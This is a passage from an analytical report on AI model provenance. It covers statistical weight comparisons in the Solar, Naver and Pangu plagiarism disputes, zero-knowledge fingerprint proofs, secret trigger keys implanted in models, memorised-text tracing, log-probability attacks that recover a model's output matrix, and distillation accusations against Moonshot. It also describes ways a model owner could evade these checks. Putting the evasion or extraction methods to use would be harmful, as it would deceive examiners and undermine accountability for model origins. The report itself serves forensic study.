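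A formula connects the two measures. If c is a list's standard deviation divided by its mean, and both lists have the same c, then:

cosine = (1 + r c²) / (1 + c²)

In the example, c is 0.1 and r is 0, which again gives a cosine of 0.99. If c were 0.23, the cosine would be 0.90 for lists with exactly opposite patterns, 0.95 for unrelated lists and 1 for lists with identical patterns. Two unrelated models would then produce a cosine of 0.95, which could be mistaken for a near match.

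The permutation test would also have prevented this mistake, because shuffled copies of either list would have a cosine of about 0.95 too.

### What the reanalysis found

Sionic AI recalculated the similarities with mean-centring. For comparison, it added INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tuned descendant of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently. All four models have 4,096 weights in each normalisation list.

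| Comparison | Relationship | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM, same layer numbers | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar and GLM, different layer numbers | Disputed | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The figures for Phi appear to come from the most similar layer of each pair, while those for Solar and GLM are averages. The most similar layer of Solar and GLM also has a cosine of 0.99, so any threshold that flagged them by that measure would also flag a Phi pair that nobody suspects.

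The correlations separate the known cases clearly. For two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers, chance typically produces a correlation within about 0.016 of zero, and Solar's correlation with GLM is about that size. Comparing every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM also showed no consistent offset, which might have appeared if Upstage had removed or inserted layers.

Some of the published details are inconsistent. Sionic AI gives a standard deviation of 0.0012 for the cosines of the 47 matched layers, but a single layer at 0.99 among values near 0.95 would make it at least 0.006, so the exact averages deserve some caution. An error of that size would not affect the main result, which depends on the difference between correlations of 0.01 and 1.00.

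The near-perfect match with INTELLECT-3 could have been uninformative if its developers had frozen the normalisation weights during fine-tuning. Sionic AI checked this and found that more than 90% of these weights had changed in the first three layers, falling to about 0.1% in the deepest ones. It concludes that fine-tuning concentrated on the early layers. Rounding may partly explain the pattern. GLM's normalisation weights grow larger with depth, and bfloat16 values are further apart for larger numbers, so the same small update could change a stored weight in an early layer but be rounded away in a late one.

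A correlation near zero removes Ko's evidence for derivation, but it doesn't prove that Solar is independent. Fine-tuning barely changed the size of INTELLECT-3's normalisation weights, so that model doesn't show how well the pattern would survive trillions of tokens of further training. A developer could also reset the normalisation weights to 1 and retrain them while keeping the much larger matrices.

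### How much of the model Ko examined

The comparison covered a tiny part of each model. Sionic AI counts about 190,000 normalisation weights, one list of 4,096 from each of 47 layers, which is less than 0.0002% of a 100-billion-weight model. Upstage's figure was 0.0004%, probably because each layer has two such lists, one before attention and one after. For Solar's 48 layers, that gives 48 × 2 × 4,096, or about 393,000 weights, which is 0.0004% of 100 billion.

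The 0.0004% figure is the share of Solar's weights that Ko's comparison covered, so it doesn't show whether the rest match GLM's. Some coverage misinterpreted it. KoreaTechDesk reports that only 0.0004% of Solar's weights matched GLM's and that the other 99.9996% were unique. Digital Today attributes a similar claim to Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon.

Even a few thousand numbers, a small share of a model's weights, can give very strong evidence if independent models would almost never agree on them. The correlation with INTELLECT-3 shows that normalisation weights can have a recognisable pattern. Ko's error was to use a measure in which the shared average hid this pattern.

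### Upstage's evidence

Upstage held a public meeting on 2 January. About 70 people from industry and government attended, and about 2,000 watched live. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion and presented Upstage's own correlation analysis, which found no match between Solar's pattern and those of other models.

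Kim also presented training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In the logs, the error started high and gradually fell while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose, as expected when training starts from random weights. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so with Solar's vocabulary of 196,000 tokens, the usual error measure would start near the natural logarithm of 196,000, or about 12.2. A model that started from GLM's complete weights would begin much lower.

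A high starting error is weaker evidence of training from scratch if the developer also replaced the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. A copied model with new random embeddings would also predict poorly at first, though it should recover much faster. The checkpoints are therefore more useful than the logs. An outside examiner could compare GLM with the earliest checkpoint, saved before training could obscure any inherited weights, and then follow the weights from each checkpoint to the next.

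Kim's argument about the tokenizer is less convincing. He compared Solar's vocabulary with one of about 150,000 tokens and found roughly 80,000 in common, or 41% of Solar's. He considered an overlap of more than 70% typical of related tokenizers. But the same 80,000 tokens make up about 53% of the smaller vocabulary, so the percentage depends on which vocabulary is used as the denominator. A low overlap also does not rule out copied layers, because a developer can change a model's tokenizer and keep its layers.

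Ko deleted his original report. In a later post, he attributed similarities between the models' token embeddings to a nearly identical design and training code, and claimed that Upstage had reused Zhipu's training code. Kim replied that major developers don't publish their training code, so Upstage could not have copied it. He said Upstage had used parts of a public codebase for running the model and had corrected the licence notice. Reusing code may raise licensing questions, but it isn't derivation as this report uses the term.

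Ko then apologised for raising the allegation without checking it enough. Asia Business Daily dates his statement to 3 January, the day after the meeting. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* dates an apology to 2 January and quotes different wording, so he may have made two statements. In the Venture Square version, he accepted that the cosine similarity of layer values was not enough to establish shared weights. Upstage was one of three teams remaining in the competition in August, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG, SKT, and Upstage Advance in IAFM Phase 2* (2026).

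### When a high similarity did mean reuse

Another entrant in the same competition soon faced a similar accusation, and this time the similarity came from actual reuse. HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Sync, from the Korean company Naver Cloud, includes a vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the language model can process. Lee's *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* reports that outside developers found a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a correlation of at least 98.98% between this encoder and the one in Alibaba's Qwen models.

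Mean-centring had reduced Solar's apparent match from 0.95 to 0.01. It made almost no difference to the similarity between Naver's encoder and Qwen's, so a shared average can't explain that similarity. Naver acknowledged that it had fine-tuned Qwen's encoder, but maintained that it had developed the language model itself.

Naver's complete system is partly derived from Qwen by the definition used here, even if its language model is independent. An examiner who compared only the language models would have missed the reuse, and one who reported a single average for the whole system could have understated it. Weight comparison can't determine whether a borrowed encoder breaks a "from scratch" rule, because that depends on what the rule means.

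### The claim about Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, on 30 June 2025. An MoE model has several alternative versions of each hidden layer, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. A group calling itself HonestAGI soon claimed that Huawei had made the model by upcycling (copying and enlarging) Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, which has no experts.

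*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out HonestAGI's evidence. Ko's mean-centring removes the average level of each layer's weights and compares the pattern inside the layer. Yoon and colleagues instead reduced each matrix to one number, the standard deviation of its weights, and compared how that number varies from layer to layer.

Their method has three steps:

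1. Calculate the standard deviation of the query, key, value and output matrices in every attention layer.
2. For each kind of matrix, list the results from the first layer to the last, then rescale the list to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' lists, stretching the shorter one if the models have different numbers of layers.

Pangu's correlations with Qwen2.5 14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key matrices, 0.939 for the value matrices and 0.973 for the output matrices, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of 12 models, including Llama, Qwen and OLMoE models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the pair of Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B was a clear outlier.

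Yoon and colleagues also tested known descendants. The curves of Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B and two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B were almost identical to those of their parents. The most relevant control was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. Its curves were also similar to its parent's.

### What the spread of weights can show

These controls make the accusation against Huawei stronger than Ko's original claim, but the statistic discards almost all the information about individual weights. If a developer replaced each attention matrix in a model with random numbers of the same spread, the statistic would still give a correlation of about 1 with the original model, even though the new matrices contained none of the original weights.

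Two models can also have similar curves because the spread of their weights changes with depth in a similar way. Suppose the standard deviations in one five-layer model are 0.020, 0.021, 0.022, 0.023 and 0.024, and those in another are 0.030, 0.036, 0.033, 0.042 and 0.039. The second model's weights are much more spread out, and its standard deviations don't rise at every layer, but the correlation is still 0.8 because both sets of values generally rise with depth.

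The spectral energy measure in *Who Built This Model?* is nearly the same statistic as the standard deviations compared here. It gave raised scores to models that shared only a series. For a matrix of N weights with an average close to zero, the standard deviation is about the Frobenius norm divided by √N. If the matrices have the same shape in every layer, dividing by √N changes every value in the list by the same factor, which the rescaling in step 2 removes. A similar training recipe can therefore raise this score too, without any shared weights.

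The results from Yoon and colleagues are consistent with this, since correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. If the pairs near 0.9 share a recipe but not weights, Pangu's average of 0.927 is only slightly higher than a recipe alone can produce. In that case, Huawei could have followed Qwen's published design closely and still started from random weights.

The permutation test can't supply a baseline here because shuffling a matrix leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so every shuffled copy would have the same score as the original. The baseline has to come from other models, ideally independent ones with the same design as Qwen2.5 14B and a similar training recipe. The 12 models make 66 pairs, but few of those pairs resemble the disputed one that closely.

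After the original repository disappeared, the GitHub user sweetsky123 (2025) posted a copy with further comparisons, titled *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. The document reports that Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B also have similar curves for their normalisation weights, the sizes of their activations, and the constants added to the queries, keys and values. Early Qwen generations used these constants, but most other open models had dropped them. The document argues that so many similarities are unlikely to be coincidences.

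The argument has some force, particularly because the two models share an unusual design choice and the spread of the constants varies across the layers in a similar way. But these pieces of evidence are not independent, because they all follow changes from layer to layer. One shared cause, whether copied weights or a copied recipe, could produce them all. The same document acknowledges that some other models overlap in their value and output matrices, the two kinds with the highest correlations for Pangu. It also mentions messages from people claiming to be Huawei insiders, but describes them as unverifiable.

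Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denies the accusation. According to The Decoder, the lab says it trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend hardware and did not continue training another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* dates the statement to 5 July and adds that Huawei acknowledged referring to other developers' open-source code. Using such code is compatible with training the weights independently, as it was in Upstage's case. Early checkpoints would be stronger evidence for Huawei's account than its denial.

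### Controls that match the accusation

Pangu was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens. Yoon and colleagues present its similarity to Qwen as proof that their fingerprint survives that much training, but this is circular because it assumes that Pangu derives from Qwen. The three fine-tuned controls had far less additional training, so they can't show how much of the pattern a real descendant would retain after 13 trillion tokens.

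Comparing the weights themselves would give better evidence than comparing their spread. AWM would be a natural choice because Zeng and colleagues tested it on upcycled models. No unrelated pair in their tests scored above 1.5%, so a score of 30% for Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B would be hard to explain by a shared recipe. A score near zero would be less conclusive. Qwen2.5-Coder retained a similarity of about 38% after 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, but one model is not enough to predict how much would remain after more than twice as many.

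The right controls therefore depend on the accusation. For Solar, one unrelated model was enough to show that a cosine of 0.95 or 0.99 meant little, and Ko could have made that comparison before publishing. For Pangu, an examiner needs independent models built with a recipe like Qwen's and known descendants that were trained on trillions more tokens.

Upstage has since built a model that could serve as the second kind of control. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started its 250-billion-weight successor from Solar Open 100B and gave three-quarters of the layers a different form of attention. Because Upstage declared the parent, examiners with both sets of weights could test which statistics still detect derivation after a developer enlarges a model and changes its design.

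## What can be shown when the weights are withheld

The second objection that *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* raises to the threshold rule is that someone who fine-tunes a published model can keep the result on a private server and offer it only through an API, an online service that takes inputs and returns outputs. An outsider then can't compare the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

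The owner of withheld weights can still compare them with another model's, give them to an examiner, or prove something about them without publishing them. If the owner refuses, an outsider has to rely on the model's outputs.

### Who holds which weights

| Reference model | Suspect model | Who can compare the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Anyone | Choosing a reliable test |
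| Public | Hidden | The suspect's owner | The owner may want to conceal a match |
| Hidden | Public | The reference's owner | Nobody else can check the result |
| Hidden | Hidden | Neither owner alone | Both owners must cooperate |

Almost all research on weight comparison assumes that both models are public. The objection above concerns cases where the reference model is public but the suspect model is hidden, as when a company builds a paid service on an open model without admitting it.

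Suppose a company suspects that someone stole its unpublished model and released a fine-tuned copy. The company can download the public model and run any test it likes, but outsiders have to trust what it reports. They also can't be sure that the company's model came first. A dishonest accuser could download the public model, fine-tune it briefly and present the result as its own earlier work. Every weight test would then find a close match without showing which model came first.

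A company can publish a hash of its model file when it finishes training. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but an examiner who later receives the file can use it to confirm that the file is unchanged and existed before the suspect model's release.

### Giving an examiner access

The simplest solution is for both owners to give their weights to an examiner, who publishes only the result. The examiner can use any of the tests described earlier. The owners have to trust the examiner not to leak the weights, and everyone else has to trust the examiner's report.

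If an owner refuses to share the weights, a court may be able to order an inspection and could also ask for training logs and early checkpoints. But a court can compel only parties within its jurisdiction, and the owner may no longer have the early files.

In both cases, the owner of a derived model could hand over an unrelated file and keep serving the derivative to customers. The examiner therefore needs to check that the file behaves like the public service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap test that could help, although its purpose is to detect when a provider quietly changes a model.

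Their program sends the letter "x" to two services several times and asks each for a single token. It records the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the likeliest next tokens. If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i at each service, and n is the number of different tokens returned, the difference between the services is:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

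Even an unchanged service returns slightly different values each time, partly because it processes requests from different customers together. The program therefore pools all the responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If the original S is larger than nearly all of the random ones, the services probably differ.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five models, some changed by only one fine-tuning step. The average AUC was 0.915. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods they tried.

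An examiner could run the submitted file and compare its log probabilities with those from the public service. An unrelated file should easily fail this comparison. But a failure would not prove deception, because different software or processors can also change the log probabilities. The service must also return log probabilities, and only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

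The test can't detect derivation. A low p-value means that two services differ, and a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 and an unrelated model would both differ from Llama 2. In the permutation test, by contrast, a low p-value means that two models are related.

An examiner can sometimes obtain the weights without the owner's help. If an app runs its model on the user's phone or laptop, the model file has to be on the device, though the developer may have encrypted it and extracting it may breach the app's licence. Developers also compress models for phones. Quantization alone should not affect the comparison much, but a pruned model would need a test that can match units in different positions.

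### Proving a fingerprint without revealing the weights

In *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues propose that owners calculate a fingerprint from their own weights and publish it with a zero-knowledge proof. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The owner first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

cm = commit(model, X̂, t)

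Here X̂ contains the token embeddings that the fingerprint uses, and t is a random number. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but the owner can't later find a different set of weights that fits it. The owner then proves three things:

1. The weights and embeddings in the calculation are the ones in the commitment.
2. The calculation of HuRef's invariant terms from the last two layers is correct.
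3. The published fingerprint comes from those terms.

The fingerprint is a picture of a dog. One neural network reduces the invariant terms to 512 numbers, and another turns those numbers into an image, so that related models produce similar-looking dogs. Zeng and colleagues showed 72 people the images for 51 descendants and asked them to match each image to one of 18 base models. The participants were right 94.7% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

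That is good for a picture, but an error rate of about 5% is too high for an accusation. Zeng and colleagues therefore offer a second proof for comparing a hidden model with a public one. The owner publishes the cosine similarity between the two models' invariant terms and proves that the figure is correct. Suppose the hidden model's terms are (3, 4) and the public model's are (4, 3). The cosine is:

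(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

An outsider knows the public terms and can verify the 0.96, but doesn't see the hidden terms. If the hidden terms were only two numbers, the cosine would narrow their possible values considerably, but real models have about 100 million numbers in these terms, so one cosine reveals very little about them. If both models are hidden, this second proof is unavailable and outsiders can compare only the pictures.

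### What the proof leaves open

The proof guarantees the arithmetic, but an owner could still commit to an innocent model and serve customers a different one. Zeng and colleagues say users can ask for another kind of proof, made with a separate system called zkLLM, that a particular response came from the committed weights. Users would have to request these proofs unpredictably, or the owner could switch to the innocent model whenever a check was due.

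The three conditions require the embeddings in X̂ to match the commitment, but don't explicitly require them to be the model's own embeddings for the agreed tokens. This also appears to leave a gap, because an owner might choose false embeddings that make a derived model look unrelated. Adding the missing requirement should be straightforward.

Even a correctly calculated fingerprint can miss a derivative. HuRef misses some heavily trained and pruned descendants, and an owner could disguise a model before committing to it, then give a valid proof of low similarity. Because the fingerprint uses only the last two layers and the embeddings, replacing those parts might also be enough to avoid detection. In principle, an owner could prove the result of a stronger test such as AWM, but the proof would also have to cover that test's matching step.

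Zeng and colleagues don't report how much computation the proofs require. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, calculating the invariant terms takes roughly 1.7 trillion multiplications, about as many as the model needs to process 250 tokens. A proof for the fingerprint would therefore cover about as much arithmetic as a proof for one short exchange with the model, and the owner would need to produce it only once. Proving that many responses come from the committed model is likely to take more computation.

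The method works only if the owner takes part, so it suits a company that wants to clear its name, or a market in which customers or regulators demand a proof from everyone.

### Secret responses

A publisher who expects no cooperation can train a model, before releasing it, to give a fixed answer to secret inputs called keys, as *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* proposes. If a suspect service gives that answer to the same keys, its model probably derives from the publisher's.

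Most of the experiments used ten keys. Each was a scrambled mixture of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, and the answer was always the Japanese word for hedgehog. The researchers added 50 ordinary examples to keep the model working normally. Training Llama 2 13B on all 60 took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

Only one of the method's two main versions works through an API. It trains all the model's weights and puts each key inside a chat-style request to decrypt a message. The researchers applied it to four models, then fine-tuned each on three different datasets to imitate a dishonest user. Eleven of the 12 resulting models gave the secret answer to every key, and the other did so for 75% of them. With a simpler prompt format, ten of 11 base models retained only 32% to 44% of the keys, on average, after fine-tuning.

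The other version was more reliable. Every key survived in all 51 fine-tuned models. But it requires the suspect model's embedding table, which the examiner combines with the rest of the publisher's model and a small secret component called an adapter, so it can't be used when the suspect's weights are withheld.

These results show that the API version works without the weights, but they don't show that secret responses survive the kind of training that defeats raw distance. The fine-tuned models had seen between 45,000 and 219,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with Llemma's 700 billion tokens.

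A publisher also has to implant the keys before release, so the method can't help with models that are already public. A match isn't always reliable evidence, either. In one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, 36% of inputs that resembled the keys but weren't keys also produced the secret answer. A dishonest accuser could also search for an unusual input that already makes a rival's model give a particular answer, then claim to have implanted it as a key.

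The researchers suggest that publishers register their keys with a trusted third party, which would reject any that are too generic. Publishers could also publish a commitment to their keys before releasing the model, to show that they did not invent the keys afterwards.

A student model trained on the publisher's ordinary outputs would be unlikely to learn the secret responses, because those outputs would not include answers to the secret keys. A match is therefore stronger evidence of inherited weights than a similarity in general behaviour, such as writing style.

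Some methods look for a distinctive response without implanting one. Trap, for example, searches for strings of text that make a particular model give a chosen answer. When Zeng and colleagues tried it on 13 descendants of the first LLaMA, the strings worked only 12% of the time on average, and never worked on four of the models. The researchers call the comparison rough, but it suggests that a response found this way often disappears after fine-tuning.

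### Memorised text

The scrambled keys also look suspicious. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) measured the perplexity of different prompts, which is how poorly a Llama 3 model predicts them. The keys scored 1,048, compared with 48 for ordinary instructions. The owner of a derived model could block such inputs without inconveniencing many customers.

EverTracer uses ordinary news texts instead. Before release, the publisher fine-tunes the model on 100 of them. To test a suspect later, an examiner checks whether it has memorised those texts, by comparing the probability it gives each one with the probabilities it gives slightly altered copies:

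drop(x) = log p(x) − average log p(altered copies of x)

A memorised text should have a large drop. But some texts lose a lot of probability when altered even if a model has never seen them, so the examiner subtracts the drop measured in a comparison model, which the publisher trained on other texts of the same kind. Here are two invented examples:

| Text | Drop in suspect | Drop in comparison model | Difference |
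|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 100 | −60 − (−100) = 40 | −75 − (−100) = 25 | 15 |
| Not used in training | −76 − (−100) = 24 | −75 − (−100) = 25 | −1 |

(The published formula has the opposite sign, but that would make memorised texts score low, while its decision rule treats high scores as memorised.)

In tests on four models, EverTracer recognised 97% to 100% of the implanted texts, using a cut-off that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of others. An unrelated model should appear to recognise only about five of the 100 implanted texts. The tested models had not been altered since the publisher implanted the texts, but Xu, Han and Xing also report that the signal resists later modification.

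The main limit is access, because the examiner needs the probability that the suspect model assigns to a text the examiner chooses. The services that Chauvin and colleagues studied return log probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates, and most services return none at all.

### Recovering part of the weights from outputs

Detailed outputs can reveal some of a model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues mention earlier attacks that used log probabilities to recover the matrix that turns a model's final internal values into token scores, along with the number of values passed between its layers.

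A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose a model's last layer outputs two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the final matrix turns them into scores for four tokens: h₁ for A, h₂ for B, h₁ + h₂ for C and 0 for D. To convert scores into log probabilities, the model subtracts the same amount from all four:

| h₁, h₂ | A | B | C | D | A + B | C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | −1.44 | −2.44 | −0.44 | −3.44 | −3.88 | −3.88 |
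| 1, 3 | −3.36 | −1.36 | −0.36 | −4.36 | −4.72 | −4.72 |

A + B equals C + D for every input. An outsider who collects enough responses can discover this rule without seeing h₁, h₂ or the matrix. A fine-tuned copy that kept the same matrix would follow the same rule, while an independent model would normally follow a different one.

Llama 2 7B uses a matrix to turn 4,096 numbers into scores for 32,000 tokens, so its log probabilities follow nearly 28,000 independent rules of this kind. In principle, an examiner could check whether a model with withheld weights follows the same rules as a public reference model. But services that return log probabilities usually give only the top 5 to 20, so collecting enough would be laborious. Further training would also change the matrix, so the rules would hold only approximately. A match would be evidence about that matrix but would not show whether the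 developer had reused the rest of the model.

### The accusations against Moonshot

Even complete access to both models would not settle every accusation of copying. Several of the most prominent accusations in 2026 concern distillation, which doesn't count as derivation because the student model need not inherit any of the teacher's weights.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic accused them of doing this to improve their own models. It also acknowledged that distillation is common and legitimate when, for example, a company uses it to make a smaller version of its own model.

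On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a more specific claim. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

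华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that developing a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. The reply was not a company statement. Given the timing, Fable's outputs probably did not shape most of K3's training, but 15 days could be enough for a final round of fine-tuning.

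China also rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation.

Anthropic made further allegations in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to WDEZ, the company alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations to Claude and trained on its answers. In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described similar allegations involving an OpenAI model. It noted that they came largely from anonymous sources and American AI providers, and that no public technical evidence confirmed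 them.

Moonshot released K3 as an open-weights model, while Fable's weights are private, so Anthropic is the party that could compare them. The possible results would be:

| How Moonshot might have made K3 | Expected result of comparing K3 with Fable |
|---|---|
| From its own weights, without Claude's outputs | No match |
| From its own weights, with training on Claude's outputs | No match |
| From Fable's weights | Match, unless later training or disguise hid it |

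Moonshot is accused of training on Claude's outputs, but comparing the weights would give the same result whether or not it did, so a failure to match would neither support the accusation nor clear Moonshot. A match would suggest that Moonshot had obtained Fable's weights, which Anthropic and Kratsios have not alleged in these statements.

Account records are more relevant. If Anthropic can link the accounts to Moonshot, the records would show that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, though not how much those answers contributed to K3. Moonshot's training data would be more direct evidence, but outsiders would need Moonshot's cooperation or a court order to see it.

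An AI provider can also prepare for this kind of dispute by watermarking its outputs. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* describes methods that slightly change the wording of a model's answers, for example by favouring certain synonyms. If a suspect model later shows the same unusual preferences, that is evidence its developer trained it on those answers. As with secret keys, the provider has to add the watermark beforehand, so it can't help with answers a rival has already collected.
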